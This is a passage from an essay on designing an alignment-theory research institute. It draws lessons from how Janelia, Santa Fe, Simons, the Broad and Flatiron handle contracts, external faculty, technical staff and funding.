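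To promise researchers long terms, an institute has to hold back money that it could use to hire more people. Suppose it has $60 million and each theorist costs $500,000 a year, including computing. It can promise eight years to 15 people or three years to 40. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years should prefer the 40, if that many suitable people exist. But experienced researchers are scarce, and an institute that can find only 15 loses little by giving them long terms.

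A rolling contract would be a sensible compromise. The institute would set no end date but would promise at least three years' notice before ending a post. At the same cost per person, it would need to reserve $1.5 million for each theorist at the start instead of $4 million. Janelia's rodent groups are getting about three years, and they mainly complain that they had planned on more. If their contracts had promised three years' notice, the closure would still have been unwelcome, but it would not have been a betrayal.

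The choice of subject matters more than the length of funding. Arc lets its investigators follow their own judgement, which suits an institute whose field is as broad as human disease. If an alignment institute did the same, its best learning theorist might move on within five years to a beautiful problem with no bearing on safety. Janelia sets the question and leaves the method to the researcher, which would suit an alignment institute better. Someone would still have to decide what counts as alignment theory, and the definition should be broad, because a problem that looks irrelevant in 2027 may turn out to matter.

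Alignment theory has no agreed test of success, which makes a five-year review like Janelia's awkward. Reviewers could count theorems, but that would encourage researchers to prove easy ones. They would do better to follow Janelia and ask what each person contributed to other people's work. A complexity theorist who spends six months on a conjecture from research on heuristic arguments may help that research a good deal without producing a result under their own name.

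Small groups suit theory well, though only part of Janelia's case for them transfers. Shared microscopes and an animal facility give a mathematician little help, but a senior theorist with two colleagues and no grant applications to write can work on the problem personally, while the head of a group of 15 is mostly occupied with running it. Janelia was recruiting leaders for small groups in computation and theory in late 2025, though its theorists work next to experimenters and have a steady supply of data to explain. Small groups also train few people, which is a drawback for alignment. In 2019 about 19 of the 190 people in Janelia's laboratories were doctoral students. An alignment institute with ten groups of three would need a separate way to bring in newcomers, such as long visits or a master's programme like Perimeter's.

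A project team could also be useful in alignment theory. Suppose three theorists prove that a new form of debate rewards honesty as long as neither debater has much more computing power than the other. They have no reason to spend two years building software to train real models under those rules, and they may not be good at it. A team of engineers led by one scientist could build it, measure how far real models depart from the assumption, and publish the code for other groups. The theorists would then learn whether their assumption was reasonable, which Resolution's approach depends on most. The team should start only when the theorists have something worth building, just as Janelia's took up tools that individual laboratories had already shown to work.

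### Money for leaving and dates for stopping

Transition funding is probably the easiest of Janelia's ideas to copy, because theorists are cheap to support. Two years of salary and travel for a theorist might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with $1.5 million for a small biology laboratory. More mathematicians might give up tenure, as Daniel Murfet did, if they knew that the institute's failure would not leave them unemployed. HHMI can promise to pay people after it closes their programme because it is a large foundation that will still exist. A young institute with one funder may run out of money just when everyone needs transition funding, so it would have to put the money in a restricted account on the day it hired each researcher.

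A theorist without tenure needs more than money to win a university post, because a hiring department needs work that its members can assess. The group leader's complaint about papers applies even more to alignment, where some organisations plan to publish through blogs and lecture notes. An institute can reduce this problem by asking junior researchers to publish part of their work as ordinary mathematics, even if that takes a few weeks a year from more urgent problems. Those who never plan to leave may resent this, but under a long forecast most of them will leave eventually.

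Arc's arrangement is simpler for people who already have tenure. They keep their university post, and the institute pays their salary for an agreed period. The university has to consent, and it may refuse if it cannot replace the person's teaching for eight years. A three-year term would be easier to negotiate and would better suit the shorter forecasts. Tenured researchers can also return to their university if they conclude that the institute's approach is wrong, and they are more likely to speak frankly about it while they are there.

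Research agendas in alignment would benefit from fixed end dates, because several compete, each has people who have staked their careers on it, and theorists can always find something more to prove. Fifteen years is too long. It would commit an institute that started in 2027 to its first agendas until 2042, and Janelia could not keep to its own dates for half that time. About four or five years would give a group time to make a serious attempt at a hard problem, even if it failed, though no institute has tested a period that short. An agenda could continue past its end date only if its supporters made a new case for it to people who did not work on it.

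The deletion test needs adjusting before those people can use it. In a field this small, nearly every theoretical agenda would pass, because hardly anyone else is working on the same thing. An idea may also have no one else pursuing it because it is a bad one. Judges would have to add a second question, such as what the group had learned that would change how someone trains or tests an AI system. Passing can also become harder within months. A group that planned to settle well-posed conjectures may find that a company's model will do it sooner, though this is less of a risk for a group working out which conjectures are worth settling.

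Researchers should never lose their jobs at the moment their agenda ends. If a group's agenda closes in its fourth year, its members should keep their salaries until their own notice runs out and be free to join another group in the meantime. Changing groups is easier for theorists than it was for Janelia's neuroscientists, who had spent years building experiments around one kind of animal. This protection would also make honest reviews more likely, because reviewers tend to be lenient when they know a negative verdict will put their friends out of work.

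## Working through external faculty at the Santa Fe Institute

Perimeter, Arc and Janelia mostly pay people to work on site for years at a time. The Santa Fe Institute does this for only about 30 researchers. Most of its members are external faculty, who keep their jobs elsewhere. With this arrangement, it has helped make complexity science an international subject. Complexity science studies systems such as markets and immune systems, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody could predict by studying the parts separately.

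### A small staff and a large membership

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, set up the institute in 1984 with a group made up mostly of senior physicists from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They thought science was splitting into ever narrower specialisms and that computers would let them tackle problems between disciplines. At first they had no building or staff. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, quotes a later president's joke that the institute's early home was a trustee's desk drawer in Albuquerque.

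Dillon (2001) found in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* that the institute had no tenured posts and that most resident researchers stayed a few years at most. Some have since stayed much longer. Jennifer Dunne, who began a five-year term as a professor (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI board and faculty appointments*), appears in the institute's tax filings for both 2014 and 2024, as do Geoffrey West and Cris Moore (ProPublica, *Santa Fe Institute*). A post without tenure can evidently last a decade or more if the institute keeps renewing it.

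The institute averages 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows, more than 100 external faculty and 1,000 visitors a year, according to the appliedeconjobs advertisement *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute*. External faculty serve three-year terms. Seven joined in 2024, including a chemist, an anthropologist and a professor of music (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI welcomes new External Faculty 2024*, 2024), and ten joined in 2025. If the total holds steady at about 110, these rates imply an average stay of 11 to 16 years, so the institute probably renews most terms.

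Members' involvement varies. Ricard Solé, who runs a complex systems group in Barcelona, has been an external professor since 1997 and has returned repeatedly. Dana Randall, a specialist in randomised algorithms, will "virtually collaborate" with other members, according to Georgia Tech's *Dana Randall Named External Faculty at Santa Fe Institute*. The Santa Fe Institute counts 110 external faculty at 86 institutions, so most have no fellow member at their own university.

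Postdoctoral researchers provide much of the institute's daily life. Those on the main fellowship stay for up to three years, choose their own research and have money to spend on collaborations. Applicants can propose a workshop they would like to organise, so fellows also help to bring in outsiders. A second group works on a faculty member's grant for one to three years, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

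The Santa Fe Institute's best-known training programme is the Complex Systems Summer School, a four-week course for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. More than a thousand people attended between 1988 and 2010. Li Vigni found that the schools taught a common set of tools, including agent-based models (simulations of many individuals who each follow simple rules), and that former students later worked at the complexity institutes he visited. The directors of institutes in Lyon and Barcelona were also external professors at Santa Fe. By 2012 there were more than sixty complexity institutes, though not all of them followed Santa Fe's model. Li Vigni thinks the model spread partly because it was cheap to copy. A new institute needed some offices, a few permanent staff and a stream of visitors.

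### Income that arrives in lumps

The Santa Fe Institute spent about $100,000 in its first year and more than $1 million in 1988. Philip Anderson, a physicist and one of its external professors, put the annual budget at $2–3 million in *Complexity II* (Anderson, 1992). By 2024 the institute was spending $17 million a year, or about $570,000 for each resident researcher. Much of that pays for visitors, courses and administration, so the figure does not measure what a resident costs, but it does show that a mature network can be expensive.

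Most of the institute's money comes from gifts, which vary widely from year to year. Revenue was $57.8 million in 2021, $11.4 million in 2022, $9.2 million in 2023 and $51.8 million in 2024. Over the four years the institute took in about $130 million and spent $61 million, but in 2023 it spent $7.4 million more than it received. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would cover about five years of current spending, unless donors have restricted their use. Companies also pay to belong to its Applied Complexity Network, where they discuss how to use the research.

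In 2008 about a third of the institute's funding came from government grants. In 2024 it spent $803,341 of federal money, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632* (2025). This was under 5% of its expenses. The institute now has less need to please grant reviewers, but it relies more on a few rich donors.

The 2008 financial crisis exposed that risk. West, then running the institute, decided to cut spending before donations fell. Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* reports that he froze staff salaries, suspended the renovation of a conference room and renegotiated the fees for visiting scientists, workshop participants and speakers. West wanted to keep scientific activity at about the same level, but visitors are easier to cut than residents because their home universities still pay them. An institute that depends on visitors can therefore survive a bad year, but may lose some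 of its exchange of ideas.

### From a banker's doubts to a research literature

The economics programme shows how a workshop can grow into a field. John Reed, head of the bank Citicorp, distrusted the conventional economics that had helped to get the bank into trouble over its loans to Latin America. He talked with Robert Adams, the archaeologist who headed the Smithsonian Institution, and the two held a one-day trial workshop at Santa Fe. Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, led two larger workshops after that. The institute then started a resident programme, which Brian Arthur of Stanford led in its first year, 1987–88. Citicorp was among the early funders.

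At the workshops, physicists questioned the economists almost every time one of them finished speaking. They objected to the economists' attachment to mathematical models and to equilibrium, the state in which nobody has reason to change what they are doing. Economists use equilibrium to work out where prices must settle if everyone chooses sensibly. Santa Fe researchers developed an alternative, simulating many traders who learn as they go to see whether prices settle at all. In an early project, Richard Palmer and John Rust ran a tournament in which computer programs traded in an auction where buyers and sellers both announced prices.

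The work continued after its first participants left. According to the Santa Fe Institute, its press has launched a fourth volume of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System*. The institute's *SFI welcomes Program Postdoctoral Fellow Shuhao Fu* mentions a journal's special issue on complexity economics with eight editors, and describes three of them as the institute's own. Most of the editing, at least, has moved elsewhere, as the founders hoped.

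It is harder to say how much this changed economics. Dillon thought it had affected how economists work and given physicists new careers, but he cited a magazine article and a paper by Doyne Farmer, a professor at the institute. Cheap computers would have led some economists to simulation anyway. The institute probably deserves more credit for the timing, and for bringing together people who would not otherwise have met, which it could do because famous scientists accepted its invitations. Anderson called this its secret weapon: the more eminent people were in their own field, the more eager they were to talk to those outside it. He helped run the institute and was describing only the people who came, but it makes sense that scientists with secure reputations would worry less about looking ignorant for a week.

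### Why there are no laboratories

The founders had wanted a much larger institute. In its archives, Li Vigni found a plan to raise $230 million, including $80 million for forty chairs, $60 million for a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The founding documents provided for experiments, and Murray Gell-Mann, the physicist who shaped the institute's programme, said in 1984 that it would do experimental work as well as theory.

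The institute raised far less than that. In the early 1990s it bought a house in a residential part of Santa Fe, where neighbours worried about traffic and expansion. The city approved the purchase but banned laboratories on the site, and the institute's vice-president assured officials that it had no plans for any. Li Vigni argues that tight budgets therefore helped make complexity science a computer-based field, and that other institutes then copied the pattern.

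The archives support part of this argument. Lack of money explains the missing laboratories better than it explains the computers, which were central to the founders' plans from the beginning. Several founders had used simulations in nuclear research, and Li Vigni himself writes that the preference for computing was there "almost by design". He also blames the dominance of physicists. Even the $230 million plan allotted less than a tenth of the money to laboratories, offices and classrooms combined.

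Even a cheap institute has some influence on what its members study. If an alignment institute offers visitors only a desk and a whiteboard, they will tend to choose problems that need nothing more, even when an experiment would show their assumptions to be wrong.

### What made collaboration work

Dillon's study was part of a Harvard project on interdisciplinary research. He and a colleague spent a week at the institute in spring 2001 and interviewed seven researchers and five administrators for an hour and a half each. The institute looked for people with a reputation for rigorous work, a strong interest in other disciplines, a talent for choosing good questions and some ability to teach. It usually did not invite back people who preferred to work behind closed doors.

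One resident, the physicist Mark Newman, had a method that others could copy. When he became interested in social networks, he read the main sociological work on them until he knew enough to attract a sociologist as a partner. The sociologist kept him from working on problems that others had already solved, and Newman supplied mathematics that sociologists rarely used. Newman also wrote with Solé about extinctions in the fossil record. The institute exists to produce this kind of partnership between a resident and an external professor.

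The building helped researchers collaborate. Offices opened onto large shared areas, and officemates had to work on different problems or be at different stages of their careers. An administrator told Dillon that she and her officemate had become much more involved in a common project just by overhearing each other. An external professor gets this benefit only while visiting. Residents disagreed about whether to hire more permanent staff. Some thought that stability would improve long collaborations, while others feared that the institute would become rigid without constant newcomers. Growth also concerned James Crutchfield, a physicist there, who no longer knew everyone once about 50 researchers were in residence.

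Dillon's project covered only institutions that had existed for at least five years, and the people he interviewed were still at the institute and nearly all happy there. Like most accounts of famous institutes, his cannot show whether less successful institutes had the same habits.

### Hype, depth and credit

The harshest criticism came in 1995, when the journalist John Horgan wrote in *Scientific American* about the gap between the institute's rhetoric and its results. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist involved with the institute from the start, complained of "tremendous hype". The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had twice spent a week there, called its work on artificial life (computer simulations of living things) "basically a fact-free science".

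Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president soon afterwards, thought many of the accusations were wrong, but admitted that some scientists had answered detailed questions with vague generalities. She stressed rigorous work and made sure that visiting journalists understood it. Researchers began to write their own grant applications, which senior members had previously written for them. The institute's 1996 call for postdoctoral researchers favoured applicants who planned to do experiments or collect data elsewhere. Goldberg, who was not a neutral judge, told Dillon she was satisfied that the problem had gone.

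Broad work need not be shallow. Newman, for example, later won the 2026 John von Neumann Prize of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. But influence between disciplines often went only one way. Solé told Dillon that physics was very useful to him in biology, while biology had hardly changed how he did physics. George Gumerman, an archaeologist, wrote to Gell-Mann to question a conference's apparent assumption that archaeologists could only learn about complexity from the institute's experts. Newman's solution was to work with a specialist who could tell him he was wrong.

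Credit is a harder problem. When an external professor publishes a paper, both the university that pays the salary and the institute where the idea arose can claim it. The Santa Fe Institute writes that its scientific impact goes "well beyond the usual measures", which may be true, but a funder cannot check it. External professors are also successful before they join, so the selection effect is especially large. Li Vigni found research centres in Dresden and Paris that had studied complex systems without reference to Santa Fe, drawing on a physics tradition dating back to the 1970s. Some of the field would therefore have developed without the institute, although perhaps not under one name or with shared summer schools.

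A network could keep better records by asking participants before each workshop what they plan to work on over the next year, then checking what they did. A new collaboration between people who had never met would be reasonable evidence of the workshop's effect, unlike a paper that someone was already writing.

### A semester instead of a week

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, at the University of California, Berkeley, uses visitors differently. Since 2012, it has used money from the Simons Foundation to run semester-long programmes, each on one subject. Professors and younger researchers leave their usual duties to work in the same building and attend workshops. They are mostly theoretical computer scientists, including complexity and learning theorists, so their work is much closer to alignment theory than that of most of Santa Fe's members.

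A semester gives people time to learn a subject, find out that their first idea fails and try another. Santa Fe's visits are usually too short for that, but its external faculty belong to the institute for years. At the Simons Institute in Berkeley, most participants return to their other projects when the programme ends. MAISI's planned semester for mathematicians is closer to the Simons model, so its participants may do the same.

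### External faculty for alignment theory

External faculty would suit alignment theory better than split posts in some ways. A mathematician can join without resigning a chair or persuading a department to judge an unfamiliar subject. Someone like Randall could help with the probability theory behind heuristic arguments while staying in Atlanta. The institute can also begin at once. Santa Fe went from its legal founding to a resident economics programme in about three years on very little money, and an alignment institute would already have a community, since Iliad runs conferences and fellowships.

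The main objection is that this model is slow. Suppose a complexity theorist visits for a week in March and suggests a way to rule out obfuscated arguments in debate. In May a resident finds a counterexample. The theorist is teaching, answers in June and comes back in September, when the resident may have moved on. Santa Fe calls itself an "institute without walls" because members keep working by e-mail and phone after they leave, but people with honorary titles usually aren't committed enough for a weekly call. Resolution's founders had this delay in mind when they objected to groups that exchange ideas every six months. The delay matters much less to someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s.

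An institute could shorten the delay by paying for a new external professor to spend a semester in residence, then buying out one course a year so that they can join a weekly meeting. It could also appoint two or three people from the same department, who can keep a project going between visits, instead of spreading its members across 86 universities. That would cost more than Santa Fe's arrangement and would reach fewer disciplines.

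The institute would also have to define its subject more strictly than Santa Fe did. Santa Fe's founders deliberately left the meaning of "complexity" vague so that many scientists could take part. Alignment is just as easy to stretch, and a professor could relabel existing work as alignment research. The institute would not pay the professor's salary, so about all it could do is decline to renew the appointment. It should therefore invite people to work on a stated problem, such as what an honest debater can prove against a stronger opponent, and renew their terms based on what they contribute to it. They should be free to argue that the problem is badly posed, since that may be their most useful contribution.

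Even excellent external professors cannot make up a whole institute, because somebody has to choose the problems, teach newcomers and follow up promising ideas after the visitors leave. Santa Fe has about 30 people in residence to do this, and its economics programme grew only after Arthur spent a year there. For alignment theory, even a resident group of five or six would need someone senior who enjoys explaining the subject to strangers, and that may be the hardest post to fill because the field has so few experienced people.

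## Permanent technical staff and computing at the Broad and Flatiron Institutes

Santa Fe gives its members colleagues and a place to work, but mostly relies on them for the technical skills a project needs. The Broad and Flatiron Institutes employ technical staff. The Broad has hundreds of professional scientists and engineers in its platforms, the shared technical facilities that serve many research groups. Flatiron pays scientists and programmers to write and maintain research software. Both offer careers that universities struggle to provide, but the Broad funds them largely through grants and Flatiron through one foundation.

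### Why universities find it hard to keep engineers

Research software often begins as a by-product. A doctoral student writes a program to analyse some data, publishes a paper and leaves. Other laboratories use the program, find mistakes and ask for new features, but it is nobody's job to respond. *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024) cites a small study in which development of much published research software stopped soon after publication.

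A university could hire someone to maintain such programs, but it would usually have to pay them from grants. According to *Windows on the Universe* (2024), a work on astronomy software, proposals to maintain software inevitably lose to proposals for new science, and short-term contracts put universities at a severe disadvantage against companies that pay more. Druskat and Theis (2025), in *Challenges in designing research infrastructure software in multi-stakeholder contexts*, describe fixed-term contracts as ubiquitous in academic research.

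Promotion is another difficulty. The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025) describes two careers in physics software. Physicists who specialise in software are often judged mainly on their papers, although they spend most of their time on code. People hired as engineers avoid this problem, but those assigned to a support service sometimes have little freedom to choose their work. Princeton has tried to improve matters by creating a separate career ladder for research software engineers, described in *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026). The ladder gives engineers positions to be promoted into, but the university still has to fund their salaries.

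Some necessary work also falls between disciplines. Electrodes in an animal's brain pick up signals from many nerve cells at once, and software has to identify which cell produced each pulse. Neuroscientists used to record from a few electrodes for 20 minutes and get about 200 megabytes of data, according to Inside Philanthropy's *"You Get Ideas." Inside a Top Science Foundation's Most Ambitious Project Yet*. With a thousand electrodes they get terabytes, thousands of times as much. Leslie Greengard, the mathematician who founded Flatiron's first centre, pointed out that neuroscientists can't take three years off to build a better tool, and that mathematicians would not find the problem mathematically exciting.

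A university group can overcome these problems while its grant lasts. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, and his colleagues spent years writing software that compares DNA and protein sequences, identifies genes and predicts what they do. Scientists around the world use it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), and Eddy compares its place in biology to that of the microscope. He had more than a dozen people working for him when the NIH ended his grant in 2025, in a letter that he recalls describing the work as having "absolutely no value to the US taxpayer". The programs will still run, but he has since let go almost all of the people who knew them best. He would like a younger scientist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

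### The Broad Institute after MIT

The Broad began in 2003 as a laboratory that was administratively part of MIT, though Harvard helped govern it and shared the overhead costs, according to Katsnelson's *$400 million for genomics institute*. A $400 million endowment pledge from Eli and Edythe Broad made it independent in 2009, and Eli Broad hoped that investment and other gifts would raise the endowment to $1 billion, as the Harvard Gazette's *Eli and Edythe Broad make unprecedented gift* reported. By June 2025 the endowment had reached $1.38 billion, according to the Broad Institute's *Independent Auditors' Reports*.

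Harvard and MIT kept a formal role in the Broad. It operates under an agreement with them and the Broad Foundation, and all the parties must consent before it draws unusually large sums from the endowment. The Broad Institute's *Board of Directors* lists 16 members, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT, the dean of Harvard Medical School and the head of a Harvard-affiliated cancer hospital. Most of the others are investors or executives from technology and drug companies. The universities can't outvote the other members, but they will hear early about any plan that might draw away their staff or students.

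The Broad's 23 core faculty remain "full citizens of their home institutions", according to the Broad Institute's *Institutional leadership*, with full teaching and other duties. Under the split post at Waterloo, Perimeter pays for half of a professor's time. The Broad instead employs staff who can continue the work while the professor is teaching. This arrangement also avoids most disputes over obligations, since the professor has one employer.

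Those staff greatly outnumber the faculty. In 2025 the Broad laid off 75 people, less than 4% of its workforce, so it must have had more than 1,875 employees, or about 80 for each core member. Most of them run the institute and its platforms rather than work for the core members' own laboratories. The platforms also serve the more than 350 associate members and outside partners.

The Broad would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. At the announcement of its endowment, the biologist David Baltimore doubted that anyone could match the combined strength of Harvard, MIT, the Whitehead Institute and the surrounding hospitals. Platforms depend on that strength because expensive machines and their operators need many nearby laboratories to keep them busy.

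### How the platforms work

The Broad had nine platforms in March 2025, ranging from genome sequencing to drug development. A biologist studying how a mutation changes a cell's proteins might need a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight, only twice a year, too rarely to justify buying one and hiring an expert to run it. The proteomics platform already has both, and its scientists help to design the experiment, run it and interpret the results. The biologist's grant pays part of the platform's costs. The staff also learn from mistakes made on each project, which helps the laboratories they work with later.

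Platform staff do their own research as well as serving others, according to the Broad Institute's *Technology Platforms*. Institute scientists, a separate group of senior staff, help set priorities and recruit young researchers. These arrangements address the complaint about freedom in the physicists' report, because an engineer at the Broad can have a scientific career without becoming a professor.

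The public database gnomAD shows how widely such work can be used. The Broad developed it with NIH money to record genetic variants found in large numbers of people. Suppose a child has a severe disease that affects one person in a million, and a doctor finds an unusual change in one of the child's genes. If gnomAD lists the same change in one person in 200, the change is very unlikely to cause the disease by itself, and the doctor can look elsewhere. The Broad Institute credits gnomAD with contributing to over 13 million diagnoses since its launch in 2014. That is its own count, and "contributing" may mean only that someone looked up a variant. Even so, few papers are used on that scale. The database stays useful only if somebody keeps correcting and extending it, and that work is poorly suited to a doctoral student.

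Terra is a computing system on which researchers can find and analyse biomedical data. The Broad's Data Sciences Platform, which had about 300 software engineers and computational biologists, built it in a partnership, begun in 2021, with Microsoft and Verily, a health company formerly part of Google's life sciences business. The partnership with Microsoft ended in October 2024, and the Broad laid off 87 people, 75 of them from the platform and the IT department, according to The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 87 employees* (2024). The institute's director, Todd Golub, told staff that the Broad needed to return to its core strength of direct collaboration with its own scientists, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. Terra was a general product for outsiders, so its engineers' jobs depended on a commercial partner as well as on science.

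New technology can also end technical jobs. In 2005 the Broad's scientists received one of the first of a new generation of DNA sequencing machines, which required different staff. In 2009 the Broad, by then the largest sequencing centre in the world, laid off some of its sequencing staff. A Harvard biologist told Crimson reporter Mathis that he knew of no technology that had changed more dramatically than sequencing.

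### What the endowment buys

The Broad's $400 million endowment yielded about $20 million a year, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, and the institute could spend that income however it wanted. Eric Lander, its founding director, called unrestricted funds "gold". The institute could use them to start on a good idea at once, whereas a grant application might take two years to bring in money.

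At the Broad's present costs, $20 million would pay for roughly 115 staff, but this sum is only about 2.5% of the institute's current spending. The whole endowment, including later gifts and investment growth, paid out $47 million in the year to June 2025. The table shows the institute's income for that year, with rounded shares.

| Source of income | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants and contracts | 253 | 31% |
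| Other grants and contracts | 207 | 25% |
| Gifts | 222 | 27% |
| Fees and services, mostly from technical facilities | 63 | 8% |
| Endowment | 47 | 6% |
| Other income, mostly licences on inventions | 37 | 4% |

The Broad protects the endowment's contribution from swings in the stock market. Each year's payment is 70% of the previous year's payment, adjusted for inflation, plus 30% of 4.7% of the endowment's value two years earlier. If a $1 billion fund pays $47 million and then loses a fifth of its value, the payment, ignoring inflation, falls to about $44 million two years later, when the loss first counts, and to about $42 million the year after. An institute can adjust to that decline without dismissing anyone, which it could not do if a grant stopped overnight.

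The protection covers only a small part of the Broad's payroll. The Tech's *Broad Institute leadership foresees reductions in non-personnel costs, facilities expenses, and salary* (2025) reports that Golub described the Broad to staff as "soft-funded", meaning that it hires when funding rises and shrinks when funding falls. A platform engineer there has better colleagues and a clearer career path than most university engineers, but not necessarily a safer job.

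### Grants, rent and layoffs

The Broad has 500 to 600 grants, but the NIH supplied 95% of its federal money, so one decision by that agency can affect hundreds of them. In 2025 the government proposed to cap what the NIH pays for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 15% of a grant's direct costs, compared with the Broad's rate of 75%. Golub put the total loss at $50 million a year, although only one grant had been terminated by March 2025.

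In June 2025 the Broad laid off 75 people, including 53 administrators and 22 people who worked in the Data Sciences Platform or drug development, according to The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 75 employees* (2025). It also limited pay rises and stopped making extra retirement contributions, The Harvard Crimson's *Broad Institute Lays Off 75 Workers in Cost-Cutting Wave* reported. The savings came to about $42 million, or 5% of the budget. In *The year ahead*, Golub told staff that the cuts were a direct response to the changing federal climate.

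Federal policy was only part of the Broad's trouble. It had already laid off 103 people in 2024, including 16 in drug development that May. Its genome sequencing platform had shrunk after Congress and the NIH cut All of Us, a large programme whose budget fell by 71% between 2023 and 2025. The Broad's federal income fell by about $32 million in the year to June 2025. But its rent, utilities and maintenance costs rose from $42 million to $84 million that year, after it opened a six-storey research building. It had planned to sublet part of the building, but by then there was a surplus of laboratory space around Boston. The increase in these costs was as large as the savings, so the Broad would have had far more room to protect its staff without the new building.

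The Broad's net assets grew by $191 million in the year of the layoffs, thanks to new gifts and investment returns, but donors had reserved most of that money for particular purposes or for the endowment. Its unrestricted operations lost $69 million. Under its spending rule, the board could apparently have taken about $23 million more from the endowment that year without the universities' consent. That would have covered about half of the savings for a year, but continuing to draw that much would soon have eroded the fund. Donors who want an institute to keep its engineers should therefore give money that can pay any salary, including an administrator's.

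Federal research funding remained disrupted in 2026. Congress restored much of the research money that the administration tried to cut, but advocates for science told Texas Public Radio that it was reaching scientists too slowly. Experts cited by Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, likewise think the disruption is deeper than the NIH's steady total suggests. Federally funded research on MIT's campus was down more than 20% from the year before, according to The Spokesman-Review's *MIT president blames federal policy shifts for big drop in research*, and MIT expected about 500 fewer graduate students than in 2024. The Broad takes its students from MIT and Harvard, so these losses will affect it even if its own grants remain stable.

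MIT expects to pay about $240 million a year in a tax on endowment returns that applies to a few rich universities. If the Broad had remained a laboratory of MIT instead of becoming legally separate, its endowment might have been taxed too.

### Flatiron inside the Simons Foundation

Flatiron avoids soft money because the Simons Foundation runs it and employs its scientists full-time. It grew out of a 2012 retreat of about 20 scientists, where the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies proposed a data analysis project. Jim Simons, a mathematician who had made his fortune from data-driven investing, decided to set up the project in-house. Greengard opened the first centre in 2013, and the foundation made it part of the larger Flatiron Institute in 2016.

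Recruitment was quick because one person made the decisions. Simons offered the astrophysicist David Spergel, then head of a department at Princeton, the directorship of a centre on the day Spergel led a half-day meeting at the foundation. A university search would have taken most of a year, though it would also have given other candidates a chance.

Flatiron now has five research centres, for computational biology, astrophysics, quantum physics, mathematics and neuroscience. A sixth unit, the Scientific Computing Core, builds and runs the computers. According to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute*, the unit had about 4,200 processor cores and 4 petabytes of storage when the institute had only 60 scientists. Its staff also help scientists with their code, because a program written on a laptop usually has to change before it can divide work and exchange results efficiently across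 hundreds of processors. Nick Carriero, one of the unit's first directors, wanted to make sure that computing never limited the scientists' progress.

Flatiron expects its software to last longer than the papers that describe it. According to the Simons Foundation, pressure to publish makes long computational projects untenable for scientists seeking tenure, and universities tend to favour writing new software over maintaining old software. At Flatiron, permanent staff maintain software as part of their jobs, and the institute releases the code for free. Research fellows usually come soon after a doctorate and stay for two or three years. This mix is sensible because fellows bring new methods and permanent staff keep the software working after the fellows leave.

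Some scientists hold joint posts with nearby universities. When Flatiron started its galaxy formation group, its two leaders, Greg Bryan and Rachel Somerville, also held posts at Columbia and Rutgers, respectively. Andrew Millis, a physics professor at Columbia, is now Flatiron's managing director, according to the Simons Foundation. These ties matter because Flatiron has no laboratories. Its biologists depend on outside collaborators for experimental data to explain, and without those collaborators they could easily write elegant programs that nobody needs.

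### Did the staff make the difference, or the money?

Flatiron's founders expected to spend about $80 million a year on 250 people, or $320,000 each, including computers and Manhattan offices. A university department with that budget could also hire programmers. To test what permanent jobs add, one would compare software written by career staff with software that grant-funded groups wrote for the same money, and count how many programs still worked and had users ten years later. Neither institute seems to have done this.

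The evidence is indirect. Eddy's group was based at a university when it produced some of the most widely used software in biology, so good software can be written without career posts in a special institute. His team remained stable as long as its funding did. The Broad had excellent technical staff and lost many of them when its income fell. Both cases suggest that steady funding matters most, and that an institute helps mainly by supplying it.

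The terms of employment seem to matter too. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, the people who left universities when a renewed grant arrived late were mostly trainees. The effect on faculty and other staff was muted, as one would expect if many of them had permanent contracts. Those gaps were short, though, and a permanent contract protects staff only while the employer can honour it.

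The Broad's early sequencing work owed a good deal to money, which let the institute buy new machines early and run them on a scale that no single laboratory could afford. The staff probably made more difference afterwards, by turning the machines' output into data that outside researchers could use. At Flatiron, the case for staff is strongest for problems like sorting nerve cell signals, which neither of the relevant disciplines would have rewarded anyone for solving. Joshua Bloom, a Berkeley astronomer with no link to Flatiron, told Inside Philanthropy that scientists without expert help often keep to safe methods, which limits the questions they can ask.

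Flatiron's weakness is its dependence on one funder. Its planned budget equalled 4% of the Simons Foundation's assets in 2017, about as much as an endowment can pay out each year without shrinking. The foundation also had many outside grants to pay, so Flatiron depended on continued giving by the Simons family. Jim Simons said openly that the foundation would not pursue anything he or his wife Marilyn disliked. Since he died in 2024, Flatiron has kept its centres and started work on computational catalysis. That is encouraging, but the foundation's commitment will be tested more when its leaders no longer include anyone who chose to create the institute.

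The Broad has more funders than the Flatiron and would survive the loss of any one donor, but its scientists and managers spend time on hundreds of grants, and its platforms must do work that funders will pay for. A founder could combine the two models by paying a small core of technical staff from an endowment and funding temporary work with grants. An institute for theory could not draw on fees and licences as the Broad does, because it would have no sequencing services to sell and little to patent.

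### What theorists would need instead of laboratories

Alignment theorists need technical staff for much the same reason that neuroscientists do. Turning a theorem about debate into a training program may not be novel enough for a machine-learning researcher who wants to publish. Research engineers on a project team like Janelia's could do it, and permanent posts would let them keep the code usable for the next theorist.

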